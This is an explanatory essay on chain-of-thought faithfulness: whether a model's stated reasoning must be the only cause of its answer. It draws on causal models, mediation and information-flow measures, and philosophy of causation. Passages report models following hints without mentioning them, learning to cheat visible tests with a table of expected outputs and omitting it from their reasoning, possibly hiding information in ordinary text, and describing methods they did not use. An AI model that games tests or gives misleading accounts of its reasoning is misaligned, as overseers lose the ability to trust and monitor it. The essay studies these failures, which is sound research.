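# Whether a Model's Stated Reasoning Must Be the Only Cause of Its Answer to Be Faithful

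## What faithful reasoning means and how causes are tested

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. When a question requires reasoning, the model usually writes a passage of reasoning before the answer. Researchers call this passage, which is the model's stated reasoning, a chain of thought. Each sentence or other separable part of it is a step.

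Many people read a model's stated reasoning as a record of how it got its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 chain-of-thought papers from 2024 and 2025, and estimate that 21.7% rest a central claim on reading stated reasoning this way. Stated reasoning is faithful if it does reflect how the model produced the answer. But the text never produces the answer alone. The prompt and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which determine what it computes) also contribute, and computation that the model never writes down may too. Some definitions of faithfulness still come close to requiring that nothing outside the text contribute. Whether this sole-cause requirement is reasonable depends on both how models work and what a cause is.

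Barez and colleagues use a simple school geometry problem as an example. A user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the perimeter is the sum of all the sides, so it needs the hypotenuse. It then writes that, by Pythagoras, the square of the hypotenuse is 25 + 144 = 169, so the hypotenuse is 13 cm, and that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. Its final answer is 30 cm. It looks obvious that the written 13 helped produce the 30, but that is harder to show.

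### How the prompt and the reasoning produce the answer

At the moment the model writes "30", its input holds the user's question and every step so far. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) sets this out token by token: each reasoning token depends on the prompt and the earlier reasoning tokens, and each answer token depends on the prompt, the whole of the reasoning and the earlier answer tokens. For whole passages, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, write

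$$p(x, y \mid z) = p(x \mid z)\; p(y \mid z, x)$$

where z is the prompt, x the stated reasoning and y the answer. The first factor is the probability that the model writes this reasoning given this prompt, and the second is the probability that it gives this answer given both. The z in the second factor is the important part. The model does not put the question away once it has reasoned about it. Attention, the mechanism by which one position in a text draws on earlier positions, can reach the "5" and "12" in the question just as it can reach the "13" in the fifth step.

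As a graph, with an arrow wherever one thing can influence another:

```
prompt ────► stated reasoning ────► answer
   │                                  ▲
   └──────────────────────────────────┘
```

So the prompt has a mediated path to the answer, through the stated reasoning, and a direct path that bypasses it. (If all of its influence takes the mediated path, mediation is complete.)

The architecture allows all three arrows, but a model need not use all of them on every task. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested which ones GPT-3.5 used. To check the arrow from reasoning to answer, they kept the prompt fixed and corrupted the reasoning, for instance by replacing its numbers with random ones. To check the direct arrow from prompt to answer, they kept the reasoning fixed and altered the prompt, either by paraphrasing it or by adding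 a remark that endorsed a wrong answer. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, corrupted reasoning cut accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while the added remark barely changed it (74.6%). On long addition, corrupted reasoning barely lowered accuracy, from 78.2% to 76.4%, while the added remark cut it to 22.8%. On multiplication, both arrows affected the answer.

The GSM8K result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a paraphrased prompt still contains the original numbers. The test shows only that these changes of wording did not matter, not that the model ignored the question once it had its reasoning. GPT-3.5 is also a 2023 model, so its scores are more dated than the method. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and concludes that a model's behaviour is most likely a mixture of reasoning (the answer comes from the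 text) and explaining (the text comes from an answer the model already favours).

Some of the influence shown by the direct arrow comes from computation that the model doesn't write down. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Dutta and colleagues, who found that models used shortcuts and followed the step-by-step procedure at the same time, with the two pathways converging in later layers. Barez and colleagues describe a case from Lindsey and colleagues, who examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. The model combined something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size with features that did the addition. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying digits.

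*CausalFlip* (2026) calls chain of thought correlational rather than causal because the model generates each step from learned conditional probabilities. This criticism concerns whether the steps track the causes in their subject matter. It doesn't change the causal graph, because each token becomes an input to the computation of the answer regardless of why the model wrote it.

### Faithful is not the same as convincing

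Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, supplied the wording that much later work uses. An interpretation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An interpretation can have either property without the other. Their example is a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and produces similar ones for a model's decisions. These explanations may read very well, but nothing ensures that they describe what the model did. They worry about a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation.

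The triangle solution is highly plausible, and a teacher would give it full marks. It would be just as plausible if 5-12-13 triangles had appeared many times in the model's training data and the model had already arrived at the answer, 30, before it started writing.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an interpretation would not need one. They also rule out scoring explanations against correct answers, since an explanation of a wrong answer can be faithful. A model that multiplies incorrectly, for example, can still accurately report the steps it used.

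Their other proposal, which bears directly on sole causes, is to judge faithfulness by degree. An interpretation approximates a process and loses information, so anyone who looks hard enough will find a counterexample to strict faithfulness. They call the strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". Nobody has settled how to measure the degrees. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

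### Dependence and description

Jacovi and Goldberg's definition does not require the explanation to have any effect on the answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) uses this point to distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects the model's decision process, and causal faithfulness if the answer also causally depends on it. The answer can depend on the explanation only if the explanation comes first, but an explanation written afterwards can still describe the process correctly.

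An experiment by Siegel and colleagues shows that an explanation can track the influences on an answer without causing the answer. They inserted random words into test questions and checked whether the words that changed a model's prediction were also the ones its explanation mentioned. One question asked whether four horses pulling a carriage were scrawny. Llama 2 70B leaned towards "neutral", but when the horses were described as "joyous", its probability for "contradiction" rose from 23.6% to 94.4%, and its explanation mentioned the joy. The score is the correlation between the size of the shift and the mention, because an explanation that repeated the whole question would mention every influential word and tell a reader nothing. On that dataset the model scored 0.411 when it answered first and 0.304 when it explained first. The explanations given after the answers could not have caused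 them, yet they tracked the influences somewhat better. On one of the other two datasets, explaining first scored higher. The test checks only which words are mentioned, and Siegel and colleagues concede that an illogical explanation can mention all the right ones. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) later reported similar tests on 62 models, in which larger models scored higher.

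An answer can also depend on stated reasoning that doesn't accurately describe how the model reached it. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model could come to use words differently from people, through gradual drift in meaning or by hiding information in ordinary-looking text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports a related view from Levy and colleagues that stated reasoning is best understood as a computational state the model has put outside itself, not as a message to anyone. The answer would then depend heavily on the text, but a person who read it as plain English could still misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

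A model's description of its reasoning can be unfaithful because it includes something false or because it leaves something out. One prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tells the model to write nothing that does not represent its true reasoning, and to leave out nothing "causally important" for its final answer. When a written step and an unwritten factor both contribute to the answer, the main question is whether the description leaves out something causally important.

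### Interventions and the but-for test

Structural equations make claims like "the written 13 caused the 30" precise enough to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a structural equation model as a set of variables with equations that specify how each variable depends on its immediate causes. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, compare the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language, because the right-hand side determines the left and not the other way round.

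For the triangle, four variables are enough, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- P: the prompt gives legs of 5 and 12.
- S: the stated reasoning contains the step "the hypotenuse is 13".
- U: an unwritten computation or memory makes its contribution.
- A: the answer is 30.

Suppose that the model silently adds the legs to get 17 and takes the 13 from its own text. Then it needs both, and the equations are

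$$S = P, \qquad U = P, \qquad A = \min(S, U)$$

where the minimum is 1 only if S and U are both 1. The direct arrow from prompt to answer has turned into a route through U. Nothing in the machine has changed. As the Encyclopedia entry notes, whether one variable counts as a direct cause of another depends on which variables the model includes.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, overriding that variable's own equation and leaving the other equations intact. The entry's example is a gas grill on which someone pours kerosene and drops a match. The flame no longer depends on the knob, but the meat still cooks according to the flame. In a language model, S is easy to intervene on because an experimenter can edit the text and let the model continue from there. U is much harder to intervene on because it exists only as activity inside the network. *Faithfulness as Information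 Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) stresses that finding out whether a model uses its reasoning requires changing the reasoning and watching the answer, and that careful reading is no substitute.

Under the but-for test, a factor is a cause if the effect would not have occurred without it. Hume had the idea in 1748, and courts use it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) defines X = x as a but-for cause of an outcome if both in fact happened and some other value of X would have prevented the outcome. In the triangle, S, U and A are all 1. Overwriting the 13 with 16 sets S to 0, and the model adds 17 and 16 and answers 33, so A is 0. Leaving S alone and blocking the silent addition also makes A 0. Both S and U are therefore but-for causes. An outcome can have more than one such cause, as in Halpern's example of a forest fire that needs both lightning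 and a dropped match.

The result of a test can depend on how S is removed or replaced. An experimenter can overwrite the number, cut the text short before the step, or replace the reasoning with dots. Wang and colleagues list all of these approaches among the tests now in use. A model may work out the 13 silently when the step is missing, but use a false 16 when the text contains one. It may also correct the false number silently. Barez and colleagues describe cases in which a model writes 16 for the hypotenuse and later adds 13 without comment.

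The choice of variables also matters. Halpern and Pearl hold that a causal claim is true or false only relative to a causal model, and that the modeller decides what to leave in the background. The gas grill needs oxygen, for example, but oxygen appears in none of its equations. Likewise, every answer in the triangle example requires the language model's weights, but the equations take them for granted. So "S is the only cause of A" can be true merely because someone left U out of the causal model. The sole-cause requirement is therefore not definite until its defenders say which variables count.

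Halpern separates general causal claims ("smoking causes lung cancer") from claims about particular events. The usual experiments test general claims. For example, Bao and colleagues' accuracy figures show that corrupting the reasoning usually ruins GPT-3.5's answers to word problems. But someone reading a single transcript usually wants to know about a particular event, such as whether this 13 affected this 30.

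### One written cause and one unwritten

If the equations above correctly describe the case, S and U both contributed to A, and neither alone would have given 30. Is S then a faithful explanation of A?

The answer depended on S, so the stated step meets that part of causal faithfulness. The disagreement is over how fully the step must describe the computation. It is accurate, since the model did use 13, but it tells the reader nothing about U. Under Bao and colleagues' ideal, the stated reasoning is the "only cause" of the answer, so U disqualifies the explanation. Barez and colleagues, who are also critical of chain of thought, require less: a faithful explanation must identify the causally important factors but need not put every internal computation into words. The equations can't determine whether silently adding 5 to 12 is important enough to need a mention.

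The case has three complications. First, U may be a backup that could produce 30 without S. Removing S would then leave the answer unchanged, so the but-for test would not count S as a cause even if the model did use it (philosophers call this preemption when the backup stays idle). Second, it is unclear whether the cause is the sentence itself, the model's processing of the sentence, or the fact that the number in it is 13. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* records support for treating events as causes and for treating facts as causes, and causal modellers tend to use the values of variables, as the equations above do. Third, S is part of a chain, since the 13 came from the 169, which came from 25 + 144. Halpern and Pearl deny that a cause of a cause is always a cause, although it seems natural to count each earlier step here as a cause of the 30.

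## Rules and designs that require the written reasoning to be the only route

Researchers seldom state the sole-cause requirement outright. It usually appears as part of an argument, a system design or a formula, and some versions are much stricter than others. The earliest relevant version dates from 2019 and concerns attention weights, which researchers then read as explanations, much as people now read stated reasoning.

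### The attention debate

Attention weights are numbers that add up to 1 and set how much each word contributes to a network's summary of a text. If a classifier of film reviews put most of its weight on "waste" and returned "negative", people took "waste" to be the reason. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this inference on recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word. They kept the rest of a trained network fixed, swapped in very different weights and found that the prediction often barely changed. For one negative review, weights that favoured "was" over "waste" gave the same score of 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed that score by a median of only 0.006.

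"Attention is not Explanation" concludes that highlighting "waste" is misleading, because "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction. This assumes that an explanation has to be exclusive, so the attention weights a network used don't explain its output if different weights would have given the same output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, rejected the assumption, arguing that attention scores provide one explanation of a prediction and shouldn't be expected to provide the only one. The film reviews average 179 tokens, and many different weightings of 179 numbers can produce the same score, but the network computed and used one particular weighting. They also objected that the swap disconnects the weights from the trained parts that compute them, so it doesn't show that any trainable network would behave that way.

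Their experiments required attention to contribute something to the prediction, but not to be irreplaceable, which is a weaker condition than exclusivity. First they forced all the attention weights to be equal. On a dataset of news topics, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped that dataset, since attention can't explain a prediction that doesn't need it. Then they gave fixed weights to a simpler model that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a rival network they had trained to attend elsewhere. On anaemia diagnoses, the rival weights did as well as the originals.

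This argument remains unsettled. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves accepted the other main finding against attention, that it correlates only weakly with other measures of a word's importance. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. Naim and Asher argue in *On explaining with attention matrices* (2024) that the formal case against attention is incorrect.

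The reply about exclusivity applies only partly to stated reasoning. The model did not use the weights on "was" in its original run, though it could have. But a prompt that directly influences the answer is an actual cause. Someone could consistently agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter that possible alternatives don't matter and still object to an actual second cause that the explanation leaves out.

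### Designs with a single route

One way to satisfy the sole-cause requirement is to build a system in which the answer can come only from the written reasoning. Lyu and colleagues proposed such a design, Faithful Chain-of-Thought, in 2023. As *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes it, a language model translates the question into a formal language such as Python or Datalog, and a second stage then solves the problem from the translation. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, illustrates the design with the question of whether an apple would sink in water. The language model breaks this into smaller questions about the density of an apple and of water, and writes code that returns "yes" if the apple is denser. An interpreter runs the code and returns "no". The interpreter receives the code but not the original question, so the question can affect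 the answer only through the code.

*Logic-LM* (2023) follows the same plan with logic solvers, and describes the reasoning as guaranteed to be faithful if the problem formulation is correct. The condition is odd because it ensures that the steps fit the question, but an account of a wrong answer can still be faithful. When the language model mistranslates a question, the solver derives its answer from the mistranslation, and the written steps record that derivation.

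Relying on a single route causes problems for these systems. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists small translation errors that badly affect results, information lost in translation that can make a problem unsolvable, and search that grows exponentially as problems get harder. A system called LINC reduces the damage from translation errors by producing several translations and taking a majority vote. This improves accuracy, but it makes any one translation again only a joint cause of the final answer.

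A more basic limit, which BlueDot Impact points out, is that the translation stage stays opaque. The guarantee covers what happens after the code exists, but not why the language model wrote that code. Suppose the model already favoured "no" and wrote a program with comments about density and a last line that just prints "no". The program would be the only route from question to answer, but the comments would have no effect on the answer. In a less blatant case, the model might pick a density for the apple because it leads to "no". The program would then use that density to compute the answer, but the reader still wouldn't learn why the model picked it.

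Concept bottleneck models apply the single-route idea to classification. In a bird classifier, for example, one part of the network uses a photograph to predict concepts that people have named in advance, such as "yellow wings" or "hooked beak". A second part predicts the species from those concepts alone. A person can read the predicted concepts, correct one, and see how that affects the prediction.

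The weakness of this design is leakage. Everything still passes through the concepts, but the concepts can carry information that their names don't describe. The entries are usually probabilities. If training rewards only correct species predictions, the first part can learn to output 0.81 for yellow wings on one kind of bird and 0.84 on another, for reasons unrelated to wings, and the second part can learn to use the difference. A person reads both numbers as "probably yellow". Forcing each entry to be yes or no removes the decimals, but a network can still learn to set an entry falsely when that helps the second part predict the species.

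Stated reasoning can carry much more information than a list of concepts. For example, a model could open its reasoning with "First" whenever it favours yes and "To begin" whenever it favours no, then choose its answer based on the opening. Deleting the prompt before the answer would leave the text as the only route, and editing the opening would flip the answer. Yet a reader who followed the argument in the text would still be wrong about how the model reached its answer. A single route therefore ensures that the text affects the answer, but not that it does so through its meaning in English.

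### What "only cause" means in the causal definitions

Most language models have no separate solver, so researchers have studied the behaviour of ordinary models to see whether the written reasoning is the only route to the answer. Bao and colleagues distinguish four causal structures. In a causal chain, the instruction affects the reasoning and the reasoning affects the answer. With a common cause, the instruction affects both, but the reasoning does not affect the answer. In full connection, the instruction affects both, and the reasoning also affects the answer. In isolation, neither the instruction nor the reasoning affects the answer. Bao and colleagues consider only the causal chain ideal, and they describe the reasoning in it as the "only cause" of the answer.

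"Only cause" is a weaker requirement than it sounds, because each experiment holds the question, task and model constant and varies only the instruction's wording, worked examples and any misleading remarks. It therefore means that, for a given question and model, the rest of the instruction doesn't directly influence the answer, though the question itself still can.

Bao and colleagues tested four models on six tasks and assigned each of the 24 model-task pairs to a causal structure. Full connection was the most common, with 10 pairs, and the causal chain was the least common, with 4. The labels depend on whether a change in accuracy was statistically significant, which makes them less reliable than they look. A misleading remark lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on FOLIO, a logic dataset, and by 1.7 points on ProofWriter, another logic dataset. Only the smaller drop was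 significant, probably because ProofWriter supplied 600 questions and FOLIO 204. They labeled GPT-3.5 on FOLIO a causal chain. The ProofWriter label is reasonably secure because other tests on that dataset showed larger direct effects. They acknowledge that no model did pure reasoning on any task, and that small direct effects remained even where they found no significant one.

The strictest wording comes from work on self-driving cars. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, study models that take in camera images, write a short piece of reasoning and output a path for the car. The reasoning has three steps: a description of the scene, a justification and a named manoeuvre. With o for the observation, z₁ to z_K for the steps and a for the action, their ideal is

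$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\,\prod_{k=2}^{K} p(z_k \mid z_{k-1})\; p(a \mid z_K)$$

Each step depends only on the step before it, and the action depends only on the last step. If an experimenter overwrites a step, the new step and those after it must form "the only active causal pathway" to the action. Changing "lane keeping" to "turn right" must make the car turn right, whatever the camera image shows.

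Taken literally, the equation rules out good driving because the image appears only in the first factor. The action is a series of points on the road, and the words "turn right" don't determine how tight the bend is, so a car still needs the image of the road after it has decided what to do. The equation also prevents a step from depending on anything earlier than the step just before it, although steps in ordinary arguments often do.

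Foutter and colleagues consider the full condition impractical to train for, so they use a weaker one. They train a critic to check whether five pairs, such as the justification and the action, are consistent. The resulting planner beats two trained alternatives by 4% and 18% on their measure of faithfulness. They note that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for the full condition, because a model can write a consistent account while computing its action some other way.

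### Measuring the two paths

A definition can also treat the two paths as matters of degree. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, use causal mediation analysis to measure the direct and the mediated path separately. One of their questions is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. They write a second version with Neptune in place of Vulcan, and obtain reasoning for each. Let Y₀₀ be the answer when the model gets the original question with its own reasoning, Y₀₁ the answer to the original question with the Neptune reasoning, and Y₁₀ the answer to the Neptune question with the Vulcan reasoning. Then

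$$\text{indirect effect} = E[Y_{00} - Y_{01}], \qquad \text{direct effect} = E[Y_{00} - Y_{10}]$$

where they score each answer for correctness. The indirect effect is what changing only the reasoning costs in accuracy, and the direct effect is what changing only the question costs. Nothing here requires the direct effect to be zero. A higher indirect effect just counts as greater reliance on the reasoning (dividing the answer between the two paths is a separate difficulty).

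On GSM8K word problems, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56.3 percentage points and a direct effect of about 1, while GPT-4 had an indirect effect of 21 and a direct effect of 30. Paul and colleagues report that GPT-4 treated the altered steps as incorrect and went on to generate correct ones. A model that checks its reasoning against the question will do worse on this measure than one that accepts whatever steps it is given, so these scores don't necessarily mean that GPT-4 is less faithful.

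Their training method, FRODO, pushes in the second direction. One small model learns to write reasoning, and another learns to answer from the question and the reasoning together. In part of its training, the second model is given altered reasoning and rewarded for the wrong answer that follows from it. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, this raised the indirect effect to 39.9 points, compared with 32.2 for ordinary training on reasoning, and accuracy rose too. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems, but the design shows how easy it is to confuse training a model to rely on its text with training it to obey its text. Paul and colleagues also concede that their measure does not evaluate the model's real internal process.

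### Faithfulness as information flow

Jia and colleagues give the most developed definition of this kind, which requires three properties together. They write P for the prompt, C for the stated reasoning and A for the answer, and use entropy, H, to measure how much uncertainty remains.

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, so that someone who has the reasoning can tell what the answer will be.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, so that once someone has the reasoning, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer.
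- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Completeness is the sole-route condition, and it amounts to complete mediation stated in terms of information. By definition

$$I(P; A \mid C) = H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid P, C)$$

and entropy can't be negative, so I(P; A | C) can never exceed H(A | C). Jia and colleagues describe the three properties as logically independent. In this direction they aren't: if the reasoning settles the answer completely, completeness follows automatically.

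Reasoning can meet all three conditions in Jia and colleagues' definition without revealing that a hint determined the answer. Suppose a prompt suggests that the answer is 42. The model bends its calculation to reach 42, writes "so the answer is 42" without mentioning the hint, and then copies the number from its own text. The reasoning settles the answer, so it is sufficient and therefore complete. Overwriting the last line with 41 changes the answer to 41, so the reasoning is also necessary. The definition does catch the failure that Jia and colleagues use as their main example, in which the hint changes the answer but leaves the reasoning almost the same.

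To measure the properties, they block the answer's access to the prompt or to the reasoning, and compare the probabilities of each answer with and without the block. They also calculate gradients, which estimate how strongly the answer would respond to a tiny change in each token. Their main measure of the direct path is the prompt's share of this sensitivity, and their main measure of necessity is the reasoning's share. As a check, they had four other models judge whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures ranked the two models in the same order, but the blocking measure of necessity reversed it. This is a modest test, because any measure had an even chance of ranking two models correctly.

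Jia and colleagues then used the idea in training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model writes solutions, receives a reward for correct ones, and has its weights adjusted to make those solutions more likely. Jia and colleagues change only the adjustment. One variant hides the prompt from the answer tokens while computing the adjustment. Another leaves the prompt visible but stops the learning signal from flowing along the connections between answer and prompt. A third, CoT Gradient, lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the change in weights. The fourth distorts the model's internal representation of the prompt and trains the model to work despite the distortion. All four make the model less likely to learn to depend on the direct path from prompt to answer, but that path remains open when the model is in use.

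In the first experiment, arithmetic problems came with a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught a small Gemma model to follow wrong guesses more and more often while seldom mentioning them. All four variants made the model mention the guess considerably more often. But a mention was counted whenever the guessed number appeared in the reasoning, and the model would also write that number if it calculated the answer honestly and the guess was correct. A better test changed the number either in the prompt or in the reasoning and compared how far each change moved the answer. With ordinary training, changing the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With CoT Gradient and the two masking variants, the two effects stayed nearly equal or the reasoning had the larger one. Nearly equal effects are an improvement but still far from complete mediation.

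The second experiment gave models buggy code and rewarded them for passing visible tests. Under every training method, the models learned to cheat by using a table of the expected outputs, and they passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the table almost never appeared in the reasoning. It appeared much more often under three of the four variants, but the variant that stopped the learning signal did not help.

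In the last experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on mathematics without hints and then tested with wrong ones. CoT Gradient left the model about as likely to follow the hints. But when the model did follow one, its reasoning showed the hint, at least implicitly, in about 90% of cases, whereas with ordinary training this became rarer over time.

### Consistency plus some influence

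In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) use a much weaker causal requirement. A passage's stance is the conclusion it supports. An output is consistent if the reasoning, any further explanation and the answer all have the same stance, or if a later part identifies the specific fault that made the model change its stance. To test for influence, they insert flawed reasoning at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. The inserted text has influence if it changes the stance of either the reasoning that follows or the answer. A model is faithful on a question if its outputs are consistent both with and without the inserted text, and the inserted text has influence.

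This definition does not limit how much the prompt can contribute to the answer. However, the model fails if the planted reasoning supports one answer and the model gives another without identifying what was wrong with that reasoning.

Twelve open models failed on 49.7% of the evaluated cases from a benchmark of 7,186 questions. Scores ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. The main reason for failure was inconsistency after the planted text, followed by lack of influence. Scores were lowest for code generation (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%), and highest for legal decisions (70.2%). Han and colleagues suggest that in mathematics a model has to repair a planted error before it can finish, which gives it more chances to make silent corrections. Adding reinforcement learning to supervised training lowered the score in two model families, from 60.1% to 46.3% in one and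 from 61.4% to 50.9% in the other.

The formula has a side effect similar to that of the mediation scores. Suppose a model reads the planted reasoning, names the mistake in it and returns to its original answer. Neither stance has changed, so the test records no influence and the model fails, even though it openly and accurately reported rejecting a bad argument. Requiring some influence is sensible, but planting an error is a poor way to detect it in a model that is good at spotting errors.

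### Paris, option B

Using complete mediation as the standard causes a problem in a simple case. A prompt asks for the capital of France and lists four options, with Paris as option B. The model writes that the capital of France is Paris and answers "B".

The reasoning doesn't determine the answer. If the experimenter keeps the reasoning and reorders the options so that Paris is D, a competent model answers "D". Across random orderings, someone who sees only the reasoning can't predict the letter better than chance, so H(A | C) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Someone who also sees the prompt knows the letter, so H(A | P, C) is 0. Given the reasoning, the prompt therefore adds 2 bits of information about the answer. This is the most that four options allow, so the reasoning fails the completeness condition of Jia and colleagues by the largest possible amount. The reasoning isn't sufficient either. In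 the terms of Paul and colleagues, reordering the options has a large direct effect.

But this hides nothing from readers, who can see the list of options and match "Paris" to its letter. A hint that the model never mentions could instead make it choose B regardless of its reasoning. That can also add as much as 2 bits, and the measure can't distinguish the two cases. The problem may affect real results, since the hinted questions in the validation test came from GPQA, a multiple-choice set of science questions. Some of the dependence on the prompt there could come from the model harmlessly looking up a letter.

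Either of two small changes would remove the violation. The model could add "which is option B" to its reasoning, so that the text determines the letter, or the researcher could record the answer as "Paris" instead of "B". Neither change makes the model more honest about why it chose Paris. The same problem arises outside multiple choice, as in the triangle problem, where the model can take the 5 and 12 straight from the question. If all of the prompt's influence had to pass through the text, a model would have to copy out everything it might still need.

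A defender could reply that completeness should apply only to what the prompt contributes to the choice of Paris, not to the format of the answer. This is reasonable, but it replaces a quantity that a computer can calculate with a judgement about which influences matter, and the formula was attractive partly because it avoided that judgement.

### Three separate demands

The rules and designs described so far treat three requirements for stated reasoning as one, though a text can meet any of them without meeting the others.

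Some influence means that the answer responds to the reasoning, though it may have other causes too. Wiegreffe and Pinter kept this demand when they gave up exclusivity, and the necessity condition and the planted errors of Han and colleagues test for it. The model whose answer depends on whether its text opens with "First" or "To begin" meets this demand, but its reasoning gives the reader no useful information.

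The written reasoning is the only route when the prompt affects the answer solely through it. Solver designs enforce this condition, and completeness measures how far a model falls short of it. A model can violate the condition harmlessly, as in the Paris answer, or satisfy it with thoroughly misleading reasoning, as in the calculation skewed towards 42.

A full statement of causes must mention whatever influenced the answer, by any route. Barez and colleagues' criterion, that an explanation identify the causally important factors, is a requirement of this kind, and even an explanation written after the answer can meet it. A hint that influences the answer but goes unmentioned violates the requirement, whether it bypasses the reasoning or distorts it. Closing the direct path from hint to answer therefore cannot by itself guarantee disclosure. Because mentioning a hint does not stop it from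 having an effect, the Qwen model's reasoning could become more open about hints while they continued to influence its answers.

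## When a reasoning step is one of several joint causes

In the triangle problem, the model answers 30 because it wrote the step "the hypotenuse is 13" and because it adds 5 and 12 to get 17 without writing this down. Philosophers disagree about whether a factor like the written 13 is the only cause of the answer, one of several causes, or just part of a cause.

John Stuart Mill took the strictest view in *Of the Law of Universal Causation*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843). He defines the cause of an event as the sum total of its conditions, including negative ones such as the absence of anything that would have prevented it. If someone eats a certain dish and dies, people blame the dish, though it might not have killed a person with a different constitution or in better health. For Mill, the "real Cause" is the whole set of conditions, and nobody has the right to give that name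 to any one condition.

Mill also explains why people single out one condition as the cause anyway: they tend to pick the one that arrived last. When the chairman of an assembly gives the casting vote, people say that he caused everything the new law brought about, though his vote contributed no more than any other vote in favour. People may pick the written 13 for the same reason, since it appeared just before the answer, when the model's weights and the question were already in place. But people don't do this consistently, and Mill calls their selection capricious. When a stone sinks in water, they may say that the cause is the earth, or the stone's being close enough for the earth to attract it, or its being denser than water, depending on what they want to stress.

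On his definition, the total cause of the answer 30 includes the weights, the prompt, the written 13, the sum the model computed without writing it down, and the absence of anything that would have disrupted the calculation. Neither the written step nor any other single factor is "the cause".

### Mackie's short-circuit

In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) asked what investigators mean when they single out one condition as the cause. Suppose experts say that an electrical short-circuit caused a house fire. They know the short-circuit wasn't necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. They know it wasn't sufficient, since the house would not have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. Mackie suggests they mean that the short-circuit belonged to a set of conditions that together guaranteed the fire, and that the rest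 of the set would not have done so without it. He calls such a cause an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

In the letters of the triangle example, S (the written step) is an INUS condition of A (the answer 30) if there are some X and Y for which

$$A \leftrightarrow (S \wedge X) \vee Y$$

holds, while neither S nor X is sufficient alone. X stands for whatever has to accompany S, and Y for all the other ways of getting the same result.

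In the triangle equation, A = S AND U, the silent addition U is X, and there is no Y. Strictly, that makes S slightly more than an INUS condition, because S and U together are necessary as well as sufficient for A. Mackie covers such cases with the phrase "at least an INUS condition". A real model would probably have a Y, such as a memory from training that a 5-12-13 triangle has a perimeter of 30. If we call that memory M, the equation becomes A = (S AND U) OR M. If M plays no part in this run, S and U are both INUS conditions in the full sense.

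For Mackie, the claim that S caused A usually implies that S is at least an INUS condition of A, that S occurred, that the other conditions in S's sufficient set were present, and that no other sufficient set was present. The last requirement rules out a second complete route to A, such as M. If M is also present, A may be overdetermined. None of the four requirements means that S must act alone, and U, the other but-for cause, also meets them all.

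Mackie's analysis also fits what an experimenter can find out. Someone who replaces the 13 with 16 and gets 33 has learned that the step was a cause, even if she doesn't know what else the model did. Mackie compares this to knowing that someone is at the door without knowing who.

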